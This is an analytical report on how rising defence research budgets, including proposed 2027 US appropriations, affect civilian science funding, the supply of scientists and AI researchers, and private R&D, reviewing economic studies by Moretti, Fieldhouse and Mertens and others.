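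The Senate draft protects science better, giving it $7.43 billion. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies NASA's money largely by the race with China, and gives $8.3 billion to Artemis, the crewed Moon landing programme. The race has also affected which science the senators will support. They would keep a mission to bring rock samples back from Mars, but they tell NASA to treat it as a test for later human expeditions and no longer as a science mission in its own right.

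### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration says the "Golden Age of Science" it wants does not require larger budgets. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in a speech to the National Academy of Sciences in May 2025 that years of rising spending had brought diminishing returns, and that choosing the right projects mattered more than the total spent. The 2027 request applies that reasoning to the Energy Department, favouring AI, quantum science, fusion, high-performance computing and high-energy physics. The Pentagon argues that receiving defence money through reconciliation gives it the flexibility to make large, one-time investments in new technology.

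Kratsios's argument could justify moving money between fields. It is less convincing as a defence of the NSF request, which also cuts the favoured fields, AI and quantum research. If these are the right projects, it is hard to see why the main civilian funder of university work on them should spend less.

CSIS objects that private money won't replace federal basic research, because firms seldom pay for work without a commercial use in sight. It also argues that cuts to civilian science will eventually weaken the military. Atomic physics research supported by the NSF and the national standards agency led to the atomic clock, which made possible the satellite navigation that precision-guided weapons now depend on. The example shows that civilian research can matter a great deal to the armed forces, but not how often it does or how much military benefit the country would lose from a cut of a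 given size.

Many of the loudest critics represent people who would lose money. The Association of American Universities said the NIH cut would take the country overnight from first in biomedical research to last among its competitors, which seems exaggerated because the agency would still have $41 billion. Scientists have more specific complaints. Scientific American reports that the request would end more than 40 NASA projects and close the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It is difficult to reassemble a spacecraft team or fill a gap in a climate record when the budget recovers.

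### What Congress did in 2026, and what agencies did afterwards

Congress had already rejected a very similar plan for fiscal 2026. The White House proposed cutting NASA science by 47%, and Congress cut it by about 1%, according to Scientific American's *Congress Proposes Strong Science Funding for 2026*. The Energy Department's science office got a small increase. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* describes the package as a negotiated bipartisan agreement.

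The American Association for the Advancement of Science calculated that the Senate's 2026 spending bills included $188.3 billion for research overall, Higher Ed Dive reports. That was 21.3% more than the White House wanted but 3.6% less than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

Congress looks likely to reject the deepest cuts again. The Senate has proposed modest increases for the NSF and NASA science, while the House has proposed cuts of 20% and 17% respectively (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Even the House would provide far more than the president proposed. Democrats want more for civilian agencies than the Senate draft offers. Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate committee in January, said the draft raised defence spending and left "crumbs for everyone else".

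An agency may not spend its appropriation as Congress intended. *Gil on the Hill*, a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that Democrats on the House Science Committee found that NASA began carrying out the president's proposed 2026 cuts during 2025, without authority from Congress. FAS calls the cuts illegal. The administration has also dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF.

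The NSF's core programmes have had a similar problem. Congress had limited how much the agency could take from each directorate, partly to stop it from moving money out of core fields and into White House priorities. The Senate's report on its 2027 draft says the administration did not comply. The draft rejects the closure of the social sciences directorate and requires the NSF to announce its funding opportunities on time. The House bill has fewer protections and does not mention the closure. This affects how to read the table above, because the NSF could receive its full $8.75 billion while a particular field, such as geology, got much less than Congress expected.

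The Economy Act also lets agencies pay one another for work. In September a House subcommittee held a hearing on these agreements, and much of the discussion was about a recent funding arrangement between the Pentagon and the NIH. Republicans defended it as lawful and normal. Democrats said such transfers could get around Congress's decisions about how much each agency should have. Steptoe reports that witnesses from Congress's audit and research offices testified that nobody has complete data on the size of these agreements. The published split between defence and civilian research may therefore differ somewhat from the split in the actual work.

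### The European Union

Defence gets only about 6% of government research money in the European Union, where the main dispute is whether the EU's civilian research programme should stay civilian. The law governing that programme, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. Researchers can use Horizon money for technology that later proves useful to armies, but they can't propose a military use as the aim. The European Defence Fund, which has less than a tenth of Horizon's budget, pays for military projects.

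In January 2024 the European Commission published three options for dual-use technology. It could improve the existing arrangement, remove the civilian restriction from parts of the next programme, or create a separate dual-use fund. In July 2025 it proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon for 2028 to 2034 that would be open to dual-use work.

Supporters say the present rules make Europe pay twice for similar research on drones, sensors and AI, and that small firms struggle to move from one fund to the other. Many universities preferred to keep the restriction. Research with military aims can involve security checks, limits on publication and the exclusion of foreign partners, and some researchers don't want to do military work. Dozens of German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research, although Bavaria banned such clauses in 2024.

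A change in the rules would also make the statistics harder to read. If a project on drone navigation won money from a general research programme, statisticians would probably count it as civilian, even if an army was its most likely customer. Europe's defence share could then stay near 6% while the amount of security research grew.

### Russia and China

Russia publishes its planned spending on civilian research, but since its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has classified a growing part of the federal budget, by most estimates between a quarter and a third. Outsiders can see some of the money that goes to civilian institutes but very little of what goes to military research.

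Inflation is another difficulty. Russian consumer prices rose by about 12% in 2022, 7% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A laboratory whose budget stayed the same in roubles would have lost about a quarter of its buying power, and probably more if it relied on imported instruments, which sanctions made scarce and expensive. President Vladimir Putin has set a target of raising total research spending, which has been near 1% of national output for most of the past two decades, to 2% by 2030. Even if Russia reached the target, a large part of the growth could be weapons development.

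China publishes more about its research than Russia does, but not how it divides the money between security-priority and civilian research. Its annual statistics give total research spending and break it down by type (basic research, applied research and development) and by who carries out the work. According to CSIS, China recently overtook the United States in total research spending. It raised its appropriations for basic science by 16.3%, but the United States still spends more on basic research.

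The Chinese government does not publish a defence share of its research budget comparable with the OECD's figures. Its 2019 defence white paper divided military spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment accounted for 41% of spending in 2017, but that category combines research and testing with buying, repairing and storing weapons. The government's military-civil fusion policy also encourages civilian laboratories and firms to work with the armed forces, so the same project may serve both civilian and military purposes.

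Some of the money is outside the state budget. CSIS notes that Beijing requires its largest state-owned companies to invest their own revenue in research. A shipbuilder that makes both ferries and destroyers could pay for engine research this way, and the spending would appear in the national total as company research.

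## What happens to the supply of scientists and engineers?

If Congress passed the Senate's draft for 2027, the Pentagon's research account could grow by as much as 36% in a year, but the number of people able to do the research would grow much more slowly. M. H. Trytten, who ran the National Research Council's office of scientific personnel after the Second World War, estimated that it took about twelve years to train a scientist, counting from the start of high school (quoted in Stone, 2026, *'The Danger Lies in the Future'*).

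A programme that starts suddenly therefore has to hire mostly people who already have jobs. It can find a few others among retired engineers, immigrants and students about to graduate, and ask its staff to work longer hours. If it hires professors, it may slow the training of new scientists.

### Higher pay or more research?

Salaries make up most research spending. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, and found that scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly when government research spending rose. This was particularly true in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

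According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP magazine article about this research, Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994. Pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This contrast makes the finding more convincing, since a general boom should have raised pay in all these fields.

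Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high, because they count pay rises as extra research. If so, about a quarter to a third of the apparent effect was only higher pay. Forbes ASAP goes further and claims that most of the money went into salaries.

Firms without government contracts have to pay more too. A computer manufacturer that wants to keep its electrical engineers must match what defence contractors offer, which leaves it less money for research. Goolsbee calls this direct crowding out of private invention. However, a study quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump* found that government research money led firms to employ more researchers, not just pay them more.

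Higher pay moves money from taxpayers to scientists, so it isn't a pure loss, and it may also persuade more students to become scientists. Goolsbee accepts this second benefit but thinks raising every scientist's salary is a roundabout way to get it.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has N specialists, P of whom work for private employers, and the government decides to hire G more. The effect depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which the number of specialists grows when pay rises by 1%. The private demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which private employers cut their specialist staff when pay rises by 1%.

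If pay rises by a fraction w, then sNw people enter the field and dPw people leave private employers. Together they have to fill the G new jobs, which gives

w = G / (sN + dP)

With N = 100,000, P = 50,000, G = 10,000 and d = 1, the table compares a field that newcomers enter slowly with one they enter quickly.

| Result | s = 0.2 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in pay | 14.3% | 4% |
| People who leave private employers | about 7,100 | 2,000 |
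| People who enter the field | about 2,900 | 8,000 |
| Rise in the government's payroll for specialists | 37% | 25% |

The government gets its 10,000 people at either value of s, and its specialist staff grows by 20%. But when s is 0.2, the country has only 2.9% more specialists in total, and most of the new programme's staff come from private research. The low value might fit the first year or two of a programme, and the high value might fit its tenth year, once students have had time to respond to better pay.

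The example assumes that all specialists earn the same and can do one another's jobs, and that the elasticities stay constant. It leaves out any new private research the programme might prompt. It also assumes that the government hires all 10,000 people and keeps the 50,000 it already has, whatever the wage. A programme with a fixed budget would hire fewer people as pay rose, and so take fewer from private employers.

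The outcome also depends heavily on how much more those employers will pay to keep their staff. A laboratory with a fixed payroll has a d of about 1, because a 1% rise in pay forces it to employ about 1% fewer people. A rich company may have a much lower d. If d were 0.2 for every private employer and s were also 0.2, pay would rise by 33% and they would lose only about 3,300 people. Laboratories with fixed grants will probably lose more specialists than rich companies that employ the same kind.

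### Scientists and the draft in the Second World War

In a large war, governments don't have to rely on pay to recruit scientists and engineers. The United States began preparing in 1940 with the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, which officials kept on punch cards. A Swann Galleries auction catalogue describes the roster as an attempt to make recruiting for war research more efficient. Delo (1948), in *Scientists in Uniform, World War II*, a report for the US Army, says it reached about 400,000 people, not all of them scientists.

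OSRD, the wartime research office, recruited quickly. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, its work already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* describes a proposal to gather scientists from across the country in a few huge government laboratories. That would have disrupted university teaching and delayed industrial research, so OSRD let most of them work where they already were. Radar was an exception, and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew to more than 4,000 people.

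During World War II, the US Army was drafting scientists. Time reported that Sir Hector Hetherington, the head of Glasgow University, warned the Americans that they could turn a chemist into a soldier fairly quickly, but not a soldier into a chemist. Selective Service, the agency that ran the draft, had no special procedure for scientists. Deferments were short, and employers had to keep presenting new evidence to keep the same people. Universities had no common standard for requesting exemptions. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1942 that some requested deferments for almost all their students, while Harvard did not request them even for its technicians.

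Delo studied how well the armed forces had used the scientists they got. Scientific societies sent their members 134,598 questionnaires, and about half came back, including 15,157 from people who had served. Nearly 37% of those who had served said the services had made poor use of their technical skills or none at all. The figure was 48% for draftees and 23% for those who had entered directly as officers. When civil and mechanical engineers compared their civilian and military work, about 75% reported excellent use of their skills in their civilian jobs, and 34% did so for their military work. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the actual level of waste could be lower.

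Delo blames much of this on interviewers at reception centres, who seldom knew any science, and on rules that put physical fitness ahead of technical skill. The army sometimes sent enlisted scientists back to work beside their former colleagues, for much less pay and under military discipline. In September 1944 it created a special detachment, which eventually moved about 2,000 of them into technical duties.

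The war also interrupted training. Stone cites a 1947 report to President Truman, which estimated that the country had 90,000 fewer science graduates and 5,000 fewer people with science doctorates than if prewar trends had continued. American universities awarded nearly 1,900 science doctorates in 1941, so the doctoral shortfall equaled more than two and a half years of output at that rate.

During the Korean War, Truman's government let college students defer military service from 1951 if they did well enough on a national test or ranked high enough in their class. Students in any subject could apply, but 68% of engineering freshmen passed the first test, compared with 27% of those studying education. Trytten, who had designed the plan, argued that drafting everyone equally would weaken the country. James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought the plan was elitist and wanted young men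 to serve first and study afterwards. Stone also considers the plan unfair, because it mostly protected white men from better-off families and left poorer and Black men more likely to be drafted.

### The boom and bust in American physics

After 1945 the US government needed far more physicists, and this time it paid to train them. In an MIT lecture, the historian Kaiser (2020) reported that defence-related agencies provided 96% of the money for basic physics research at American universities in 1949, and 98% in 1954. These figures include the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

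The number of new physics doctorates per year doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, according to *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012). At the 1930s growth rate, doubling would have taken eighteen years. Part of the increase was recovery from the war, when many students had left to fight or to work on weapons, and part came from veterans studying at government expense. Universities also opened new programmes, and the number awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

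*Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes how the U.S. government also brought in thousands of scientists and engineers from Europe, including many from defeated Germany. This was much quicker than training Americans, but the United States was unlikely to be able to repeat it every decade.

A second surge followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. American officials had been warning that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. Kaiser traced this ratio to a report whose many caveats officials and journalists had dropped. The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health degrees combined, with science and mathematics left out. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one.

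In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year over the next four years. American universities had been producing only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. In Britain, which had no comparable burst of spending, physics doctorates grew no faster than doctorates in other subjects.

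The expansion drew on a narrower group of people than before. Women earned about one in six American undergraduate physics degrees in the 1930s, but their share fell to 4% after the war. The United States was discouraging many women who could have become physicists, even though it worried constantly about a shortage of them.

New physics doctorates peaked in 1971. By then the Pentagon had begun to doubt that basic research at universities was worth the money, and students were protesting against military work on campus. In the late 1960s the government had started to revoke some students' draft deferments to get more troops for the Vietnam War. Cuts to defence and education budgets followed. By 1980 the yearly number of physics doctorates had fallen by 47%, compared with 8% for all subjects. Optica, an optics society, gives rounder figures that imply a smaller drop, from 1,600 a year to about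 1,000. Jobs had disappeared even faster. At one meeting in 1971, 1,053 physicists competed for 53 advertised positions.

Economists often explain such swings with the cobweb model. High pay attracts students, who graduate together years later, so the field ends up with too many people. Pay falls, fewer students enter, and the cycle starts again. Kaiser thinks physics behaved more like a speculative bubble, in which excitement about a shortage created more excitement. He also cites an expert panel's conclusion that none of the economists' models had accurately forecast the supply of scientists or the demand for them.

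In the worked example's terms, s was high in the long run because young Americans responded to money, fellowships and the chance to avoid the draft, but many finished their training too late. Civilian employers could have gained from the surplus of physicists, but university budgets were shrinking at the same time as defence budgets.

### AI researchers

Military agencies were the main funders of physicists in the 1950s, whereas most AI researchers today work for companies with civilian customers. Private industry pays for most AI development, as Bowne notes in the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). In 2022, roughly seven in ten new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Government had been hiring about one in a hundred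 new AI PhDs.

Pay is one reason government laboratories struggle to compete for scientists and engineers. The main federal pay scale stops at $197,200 in 2026. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme announced in December 2025, offered technologists about $150,000 to $200,000 a year for two-year terms. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards alone at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That summer, Meta offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. These employers are unusually rich, and shares can lose value, but a government laboratory can't come close to matching such offers.

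The government may not need to hire the researchers itself, because it can pay companies to do the work, as the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) did. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each researcher cost a company $2 million a year, the full $200 million would pay for 100 researchers for one year.

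Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its slow and rigid contracting rules. Their researchers may be less keen. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew the contract.

Fewer people are available for classified work. Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, and a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those born abroad have since become US citizens, so these figures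 don't measure how many could get a clearance.

Suppose only 40,000 of the 100,000 specialists can get clearances, and 20,000 of these work for private employers. If those 40,000 formed a separate labour market, with s = 0.2 and d = 1, the formula above implies that hiring 10,000 of them would raise their pay by roughly 36%, compared with 14.3% in the open market. The real increase would probably be smaller, since companies could replace the citizens they lost with foreign specialists.

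Recent US rules make it harder to recruit foreign scientists and engineers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire foreign specialists. Since April 2025, a law has also barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless officials grant a waiver. Such rules may protect secrets, but they also limit immigration, one of the few quick ways to increase the number of specialists.

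AI might eventually do some of the research itself, so that the supply of scientists and engineers limits research less. A security-priority programme could then expand partly by buying compute, and it would compete with civilian laboratories more for chips and less for staff.

There seem to be no public figures on how many AI researchers have moved from civilian to defence work since the current race began. Contract announcements give a maximum price but not the number of people assigned. Public statistics on clearances don't show how many holders are AI researchers, and the household survey that Goolsbee used has no separate category for them. Even with a complete list of jobs, some people would be hard to classify, such as an engineer who improves a general model that both hospitals and the air force use. Payroll or tax records could at least show researchers moving between employers,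 but not those who switched to military projects without changing jobs.

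## Does defence research spending reduce or increase private research?

Most recent economic studies find that private research rises after defence research does, at least for some years. This can happen even when a defence programme hires engineers away from companies. The programme may pay for a laboratory that a firm later uses for its own products, or teach a scientist a method that works just as well on civilian problems. Economists disagree much more about whether defence research makes the wider economy more productive.

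### Why a simple comparison misleads

Private research tends to grow in the industries where government research money grows, but that does not show that one causes the other. A simple comparison will overstate the money's effect if a government gives it to aircraft firms because they are already doing well, and will make the money look useless or even harmful if it goes to an industry in trouble.

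Wars also make it harder to isolate the effect of defence research spending on private research. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American aircraft makers could expect more orders for military planes, so they might have spent more of their own money on research even if the government had left its research budget unchanged. Elections can also obscure the effect, since a party that favours a larger military may also cut business taxes, which could itself change private research spending.

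### Predicted defence research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. They compared the research firms funded themselves with the government-funded research firms had carried out the year before. Both measures exclude research done in universities and government laboratories.

To separate cause from coincidence, they used an instrumental variable. This is something that changes government research money but should have no other way of affecting private research. Theirs is "predicted defence research", and it works in five steps:

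1. They take a country's total defence research budget for the year, which depends mostly on wars, threats and elections, and very little on how its chemical or car makers are doing.
2. They take each industry's share of defence research in the United States and France a year earlier. The more a country's patents resemble American ones, the more weight they give to the American shares. Most other countries don't publish such shares, and using foreign ones also keeps a government's favours to a home industry out of the prediction.
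3. They multiply the two. If a country spends €2 billion on defence research and aerospace has a 40% share, the prediction for aerospace is €800 million. If the budget grows by 10%, the prediction becomes €880 million, whoever actually gets the money.
4. They estimate how far government research money in each industry really moves with the prediction. When the prediction rises by 10%, the money rises by about 1%.
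5. They measure how private research responds a year later to that part of the change alone.

Moretti and colleagues' preferred elasticity is 0.518, which means that when government-funded research in an industry grows by 10%, firms there increase their own research spending by about 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the effect is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain. In a 2019 draft, they estimated the elasticity at 0.43.

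They illustrate this with American aerospace. In 2002 aerospace firms did $4.3 billion of research for the government, $3.0 billion of it for defence, and $5.3 billion at their own expense. Without the defence money, government-funded research would have been 70% lower. Multiplying 70% by the elasticity of 0.518 gives a 36% fall in private research, or $1.9 billion, so each defence dollar led to about 64 cents of private research. This figure is rough because it applies an estimate from much smaller changes to the loss of most of an industry's public money. If the elasticity stayed constant over so large a change, private research would fall by about $2.5 billion.

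The aerospace example also assumes that each defence dollar adds a full dollar to government research in the industry, but the fourth step above suggests a weaker link. Combined with the elasticity, that step implies that a 10% rise in a country's defence research budget increases private research by only about 0.5%. In 2016, US defence research was $78 billion and privately funded research was $356 billion, so a 10% rise in defence research ($7.8 billion) would have added about $1.8 billion of private research, or 23 cents per dollar. The Senate's draft for 2027 probably amounts to a 9% rise, which would increase private research by about 0.4% by the same arithmetic.

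Moretti and colleagues also used French records showing which firms received the money. They followed 12,539 firms between 1980 and 2015 and compared each firm with itself over time. The instrument here was defence money going to other firms in the same industry. An extra euro of public money led a firm to spend about €0.85 more of its own on research. This estimate is less certain than the one for OECD industries, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

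### How well the result holds up

Moretti and colleagues tested whether firms were only responding to the prospect of weapons orders by looking at weapons purchases and military pay. Both should raise demand without funding research, but neither predicted private research. Controlling for business taxes, research tax credits and the party in power made little difference to their results.

Some other national change that came with a military build-up could still explain part of the result. Because the study works with percentage changes, a 10% rise in a country's defence research raises the prediction by 10% for aircraft makers and textile mills alike. Most of the useful variation therefore comes from differences in how countries' defence budgets moved, and much less from differences between industries in the same country. When the economists tried to control for everything else that happened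 in a given country in a given year, the instrument became too weak to use.

The extra private spending might also consist only of higher pay, a concern raised by Goolsbee's findings on scientists' salaries. In the simple correlations, government funding was associated with a larger rise in the number of research workers than in their average pay. The instrumental-variable estimates showed a similar pattern for French industries, but those for OECD industries and French firms were too imprecise to settle the matter. Moretti and colleagues stated more firmly in their 2019 draft than in the later version that they had found real growth in research employment and only limited wage increases.

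### Effects across borders

Government research spending in one country seems to raise private research spending in others. If the US government pays for more chemical research, for example, German chemical firms spend more on research. The estimated elasticity of private research spending with respect to foreign government research spending depends on how one measures closeness between countries. Moretti and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.15 when they gave more weight to countries with similar incomes, and 0.91 when they weighted by similarity of patents instead. The effect was statistically significant on every measure of closeness except education.

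When foreign firms spent more on research, however, firms at home either did not respond or cut back. Government-funded research abroad may help them more because governments sometimes require researchers to publish their results, or pay for more basic work, so firms elsewhere can build on it.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence within countries because the economists did not use an instrument for foreign government money. The sample also consists of OECD members, most of them American allies, so it can't show whether American defence research helps firms in China or Russia, which is what a government in a race would most want to know.

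### A small gain in productivity

Moretti and colleagues also estimated the effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Their main example is the American build-up after the September 2001 attacks, when defence research grew by 52% in three years. They estimate that this raised government-funded research in firms by 4.8% and private research by 2.5%, and added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which averaged about 0.4% at the time. They looked only at short-run effects within each industry, and caution that the long-run gain may be larger.

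They also warn that they do not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, so their results can't show that a dollar for missiles raises private research more than a dollar for medicine. The only alternative they examine is the US tax credit for research, which costs $11.3 billion a year and raises total research spending by an estimated $14.2 billion. Spending the same sum on direct grants would raise it by $30.7 billion, including the grants themselves.

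### Following the money for fifteen years

Fieldhouse and Mertens separate defence from civilian research. The December 2025 version of their study covers US appropriations from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, the NIH and the NSF, which together account for about 90% of federal research spending. They found 257 cases in which an appropriation rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% in a year, after inflation.

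The economists read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had made each change in appropriations. They excluded 46 changes made for short-run economic reasons, such as the extra NIH money in the stimulus law of 2009. Congress made most of the others for reasons that had little to do with the state of the economy that year, such as reaching the Moon, curing cancer or catching up with Soviet missiles. The economists used appropriations rather than spending because firms can react as soon as Congress votes the money, while agencies may take years to spend it.

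They then estimated how productivity, patents and other outcomes changed over the next fifteen years, compared with what earlier trends would have predicted. They mainly measured size by research capital, which is the value of past research minus what has become obsolete.

Civilian appropriations large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1% had no visible effect on productivity for several years. Productivity then began to rise, and 8 to 15 years after Congress acted it was clearly higher, by about 0.2%. The intermediate effects came in a plausible order, with the number of researchers rising before the numbers of valuable patents and new science and engineering doctorates.

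Part of the gain came indirectly, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210% on civilian government research. This means an extra dollar of research capital adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to national output every year, before subtracting about 16 cents for obsolescence. For comparison, they cite the Congressional Budget Office's figure of about 12% for public infrastructure.

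There is reason for some caution about returns this large, because they are averages over more than seventy years and much of their precision comes from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when NASA was growing extremely fast. When the economists left those years out, the results became far less certain. Leaving out NASA's appropriations hardly changed the central estimate in their main approach, but the results were then also consistent with much higher returns. A dollar that Congress adds today may earn more or less than the post-war average.

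### What happened after defence increases

Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether defence research raises or lowers productivity in the long run. Productivity was somewhat higher between two and eight years after an increase in defence research and lower later, but the later fall was generally not statistically significant. Their estimates of the direct effect of a 10% rise in defence research capital range from a 1.3% loss of productivity to a 2% gain, all with wide margins of error. The same calculation for civilian research gives a gain of about 1%.

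An inconclusive result does not mean that defence research has no effect. The research may take more than fifteen years to help civilian firms, partly because of secrecy, and the data cover too few fifteen-year periods to test this.

About five years after an increase in defence research spending, firms' own research capital had risen by as much as 85 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital. But it eventually fell as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. After increases in civilian research spending, firms' research capital rose by 20 cents at most.

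The 85 cents may not be due to defence research alone, because firms could also have been responding to other government spending. After a typical defence increase, civilian government research capital rose by up to 93 cents per defence dollar, and the stock of military equipment rose by up to $1.88. American governments have therefore not usually paid for defence research by cutting civilian research. President Trump's request for 2027, which would greatly increase defence research and deeply cut civilian research, would depart from most post-war experience.

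### How both studies can be right

The two studies measure different things. A company that wins a contract for a new bomber may spend its own money developing a better wing, and Moretti and colleagues would count that spending as private research the next year. National productivity rises only if the wing makes the company more efficient or if other firms can learn from it. The company could therefore spend a great deal on research that is useful mainly for bombers without raising national productivity much.

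The two studies also measure effects over different periods. The one-year response in the OECD data falls within the years when Fieldhouse and Mertens also find private research growing, before the later reversal. The productivity results also conflict less than they first appear to, because the OECD study finds a small early gain from defence research and the American study finds signs of one between the second and eighth years. A gain of a few thousandths of a percentage point a year would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics fifteen years later.

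The effect also depends on the kind of research. At the peak of a civilian increase, up to 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research and up to 20 cents to applied research. After a defence increase, up to 66 cents went to development. Basic research in physics might help firms in a dozen industries, but most of the work of fitting a guidance system into one missile must be repeated for the next. Development contracts can still attract private money quickly, because the company doing the work hopes to sell the product.

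The effect of defence research on long-run growth is still disputed. Governments have some reason to expect a defence programme to increase firms' research spending within a few years, but if the aim is higher productivity in fifteen years, the evidence for civilian research is much stronger than the evidence for defence research.

### How long the response takes

Private research may respond much more slowly in countries with small defence budgets. *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending* (Kraemer, Tomasone and Calo, 2026) followed 17 countries, 12 of them in the European Union, for ten years after an increase in defence research. The United States and Britain were not among them. Private research did not change significantly at first, then grew steadily and peaked in about the ninth year. European patent applications began to rise significantly after three years.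 This would make sense if firms first saw useful discoveries and later paid to turn them into products.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the EU countries, a one-off increase in defence research worth 1% of national output led to a cumulative rise in private research worth nearly 2% of national output. But Germany's defence research averaged only 0.07% of its output in the OECD study, so an increase of 1% would be about fourteen times its entire defence research spending. Kraemer and colleagues also assume that defence research does not respond to economic conditions, which they accept needs more work. Because they stop at ten years, they can't show whether the later fall in the American data happens elsewhere.

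They found that private research responded more strongly and for longer in countries they class as innovation leaders, such as Germany and South Korea, than in countries such as Italy and Spain. A shared European increase in defence research could therefore widen the gap between Europe's innovation leaders and its other countries. However, they grouped the countries using a ranking from 2024, after the period they studied. Some countries may rank highly because their private research had already grown, which would make the contrast look larger than it is.

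A full military build-up may reduce private investment and innovation before it increases them. In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) used 125 years of American data to study unexpected news about military spending, most of it connected with wars. After such news, productivity, innovation and private investment fell in the first years and then rose for a long time. In a 2022 draft, they put the turning point for private investment at about four years.

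The pattern was roughly the reverse after American defence research appropriations, when private gains came early and then faded. The scale of the spending probably explains much of the difference. A major war takes workers and materials from the whole economy, while a larger research budget mainly affects scientists, engineers and their suppliers.

Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the later gains to research. Ten years after the news of higher military spending, public research was the only kind of government spending still significantly higher. They also isolated increases in public research that had little connection with war. These raised productivity and output by more, and for longer, than military spending did, so a country doesn't seem to need a war to get the benefit. Their measure of public research includes both defence projects, such as the Manhattan Project, and civilian ones,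 such as the Moon landings, so it doesn't show whether defence research is as effective as civilian research.

### Has the effect changed in the United States?

Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026), in *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, compared military and civilian research directly, using American data from 1947 to 2018. They found that public research raised private research, other investment and consumption, and that the military and civilian effects were statistically similar. This is limited evidence against the idea that defence research is inferior, because the effects may be nearly equal or the estimates may be too imprecise to tell them apart. The comparison also concerns output and its components, while the sharpest contrast in Fieldhouse and Mertens is in long-run productivity.

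The methods also differ in a way that could matter. Ciaffi and colleagues mostly track spending and assume that it does not react to the economy within the same quarter. If firms start hiring when Congress approves the money, some of their response comes before the money is spent.

Researchers can also compare American states, because some depend far more on military research than others and so gain more when the national budget for it grows. In *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?*, Pallante, Russo and Roventini (2023) found that a 10% increase in a state's defence research spending led to a 1.1 to 1.4% increase in private research spending. Employment in research-intensive industries also rose, especially for engineers, which is evidence that the money did more than raise pay.

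These figures are smaller than the OECD elasticity of about 0.5, which covers all government-funded research in firms, not only defence research. Moretti and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.15 for defence money alone in French industries, which is close to the American result. The main difficulty with comparing states is that engineers can move. If a company in Ohio closes a laboratory because its staff have left for California, California's gain overstates the national gain.

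Economists also disagree about whether the American effect has lasted. In 2025 Boysen-Hogrefe re-examined earlier work by Deleidi and Mazzucato and concluded that the evidence for a positive effect was strongest between 1966 and 1985. After 1985, military research appeared to displace private research. Ciaffi and colleagues summarise this critique and reply that there is no obvious date at which to split the data, and that statistical tests are poor at finding one. When they split the data themselves, the effects of public research stayed broadly similar over time.

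The OECD study gives some support to the view that public research spending increases private research, since its data begin in 1987 and still show the two rising together. But the study averages over many countries, and a positive average could hide public money displacing private research in the United States.

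## What happened to civilian fields when a security priority arrived?

National totals can hide a field's losses, so finding those losses requires looking at particular programmes and the fields around them. Four American cases are documented well enough for this: wartime weapons research, wartime medicine, biodefence after 2001 and the race to the Moon.

### Wartime research and the rise of electronics

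At the peak of the Second World War, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight new American patents (Gross and Sampat 2023, *America, Jump-Started*). That share was more than five times its prewar level and nearly twice its level at the height of the Cold War.

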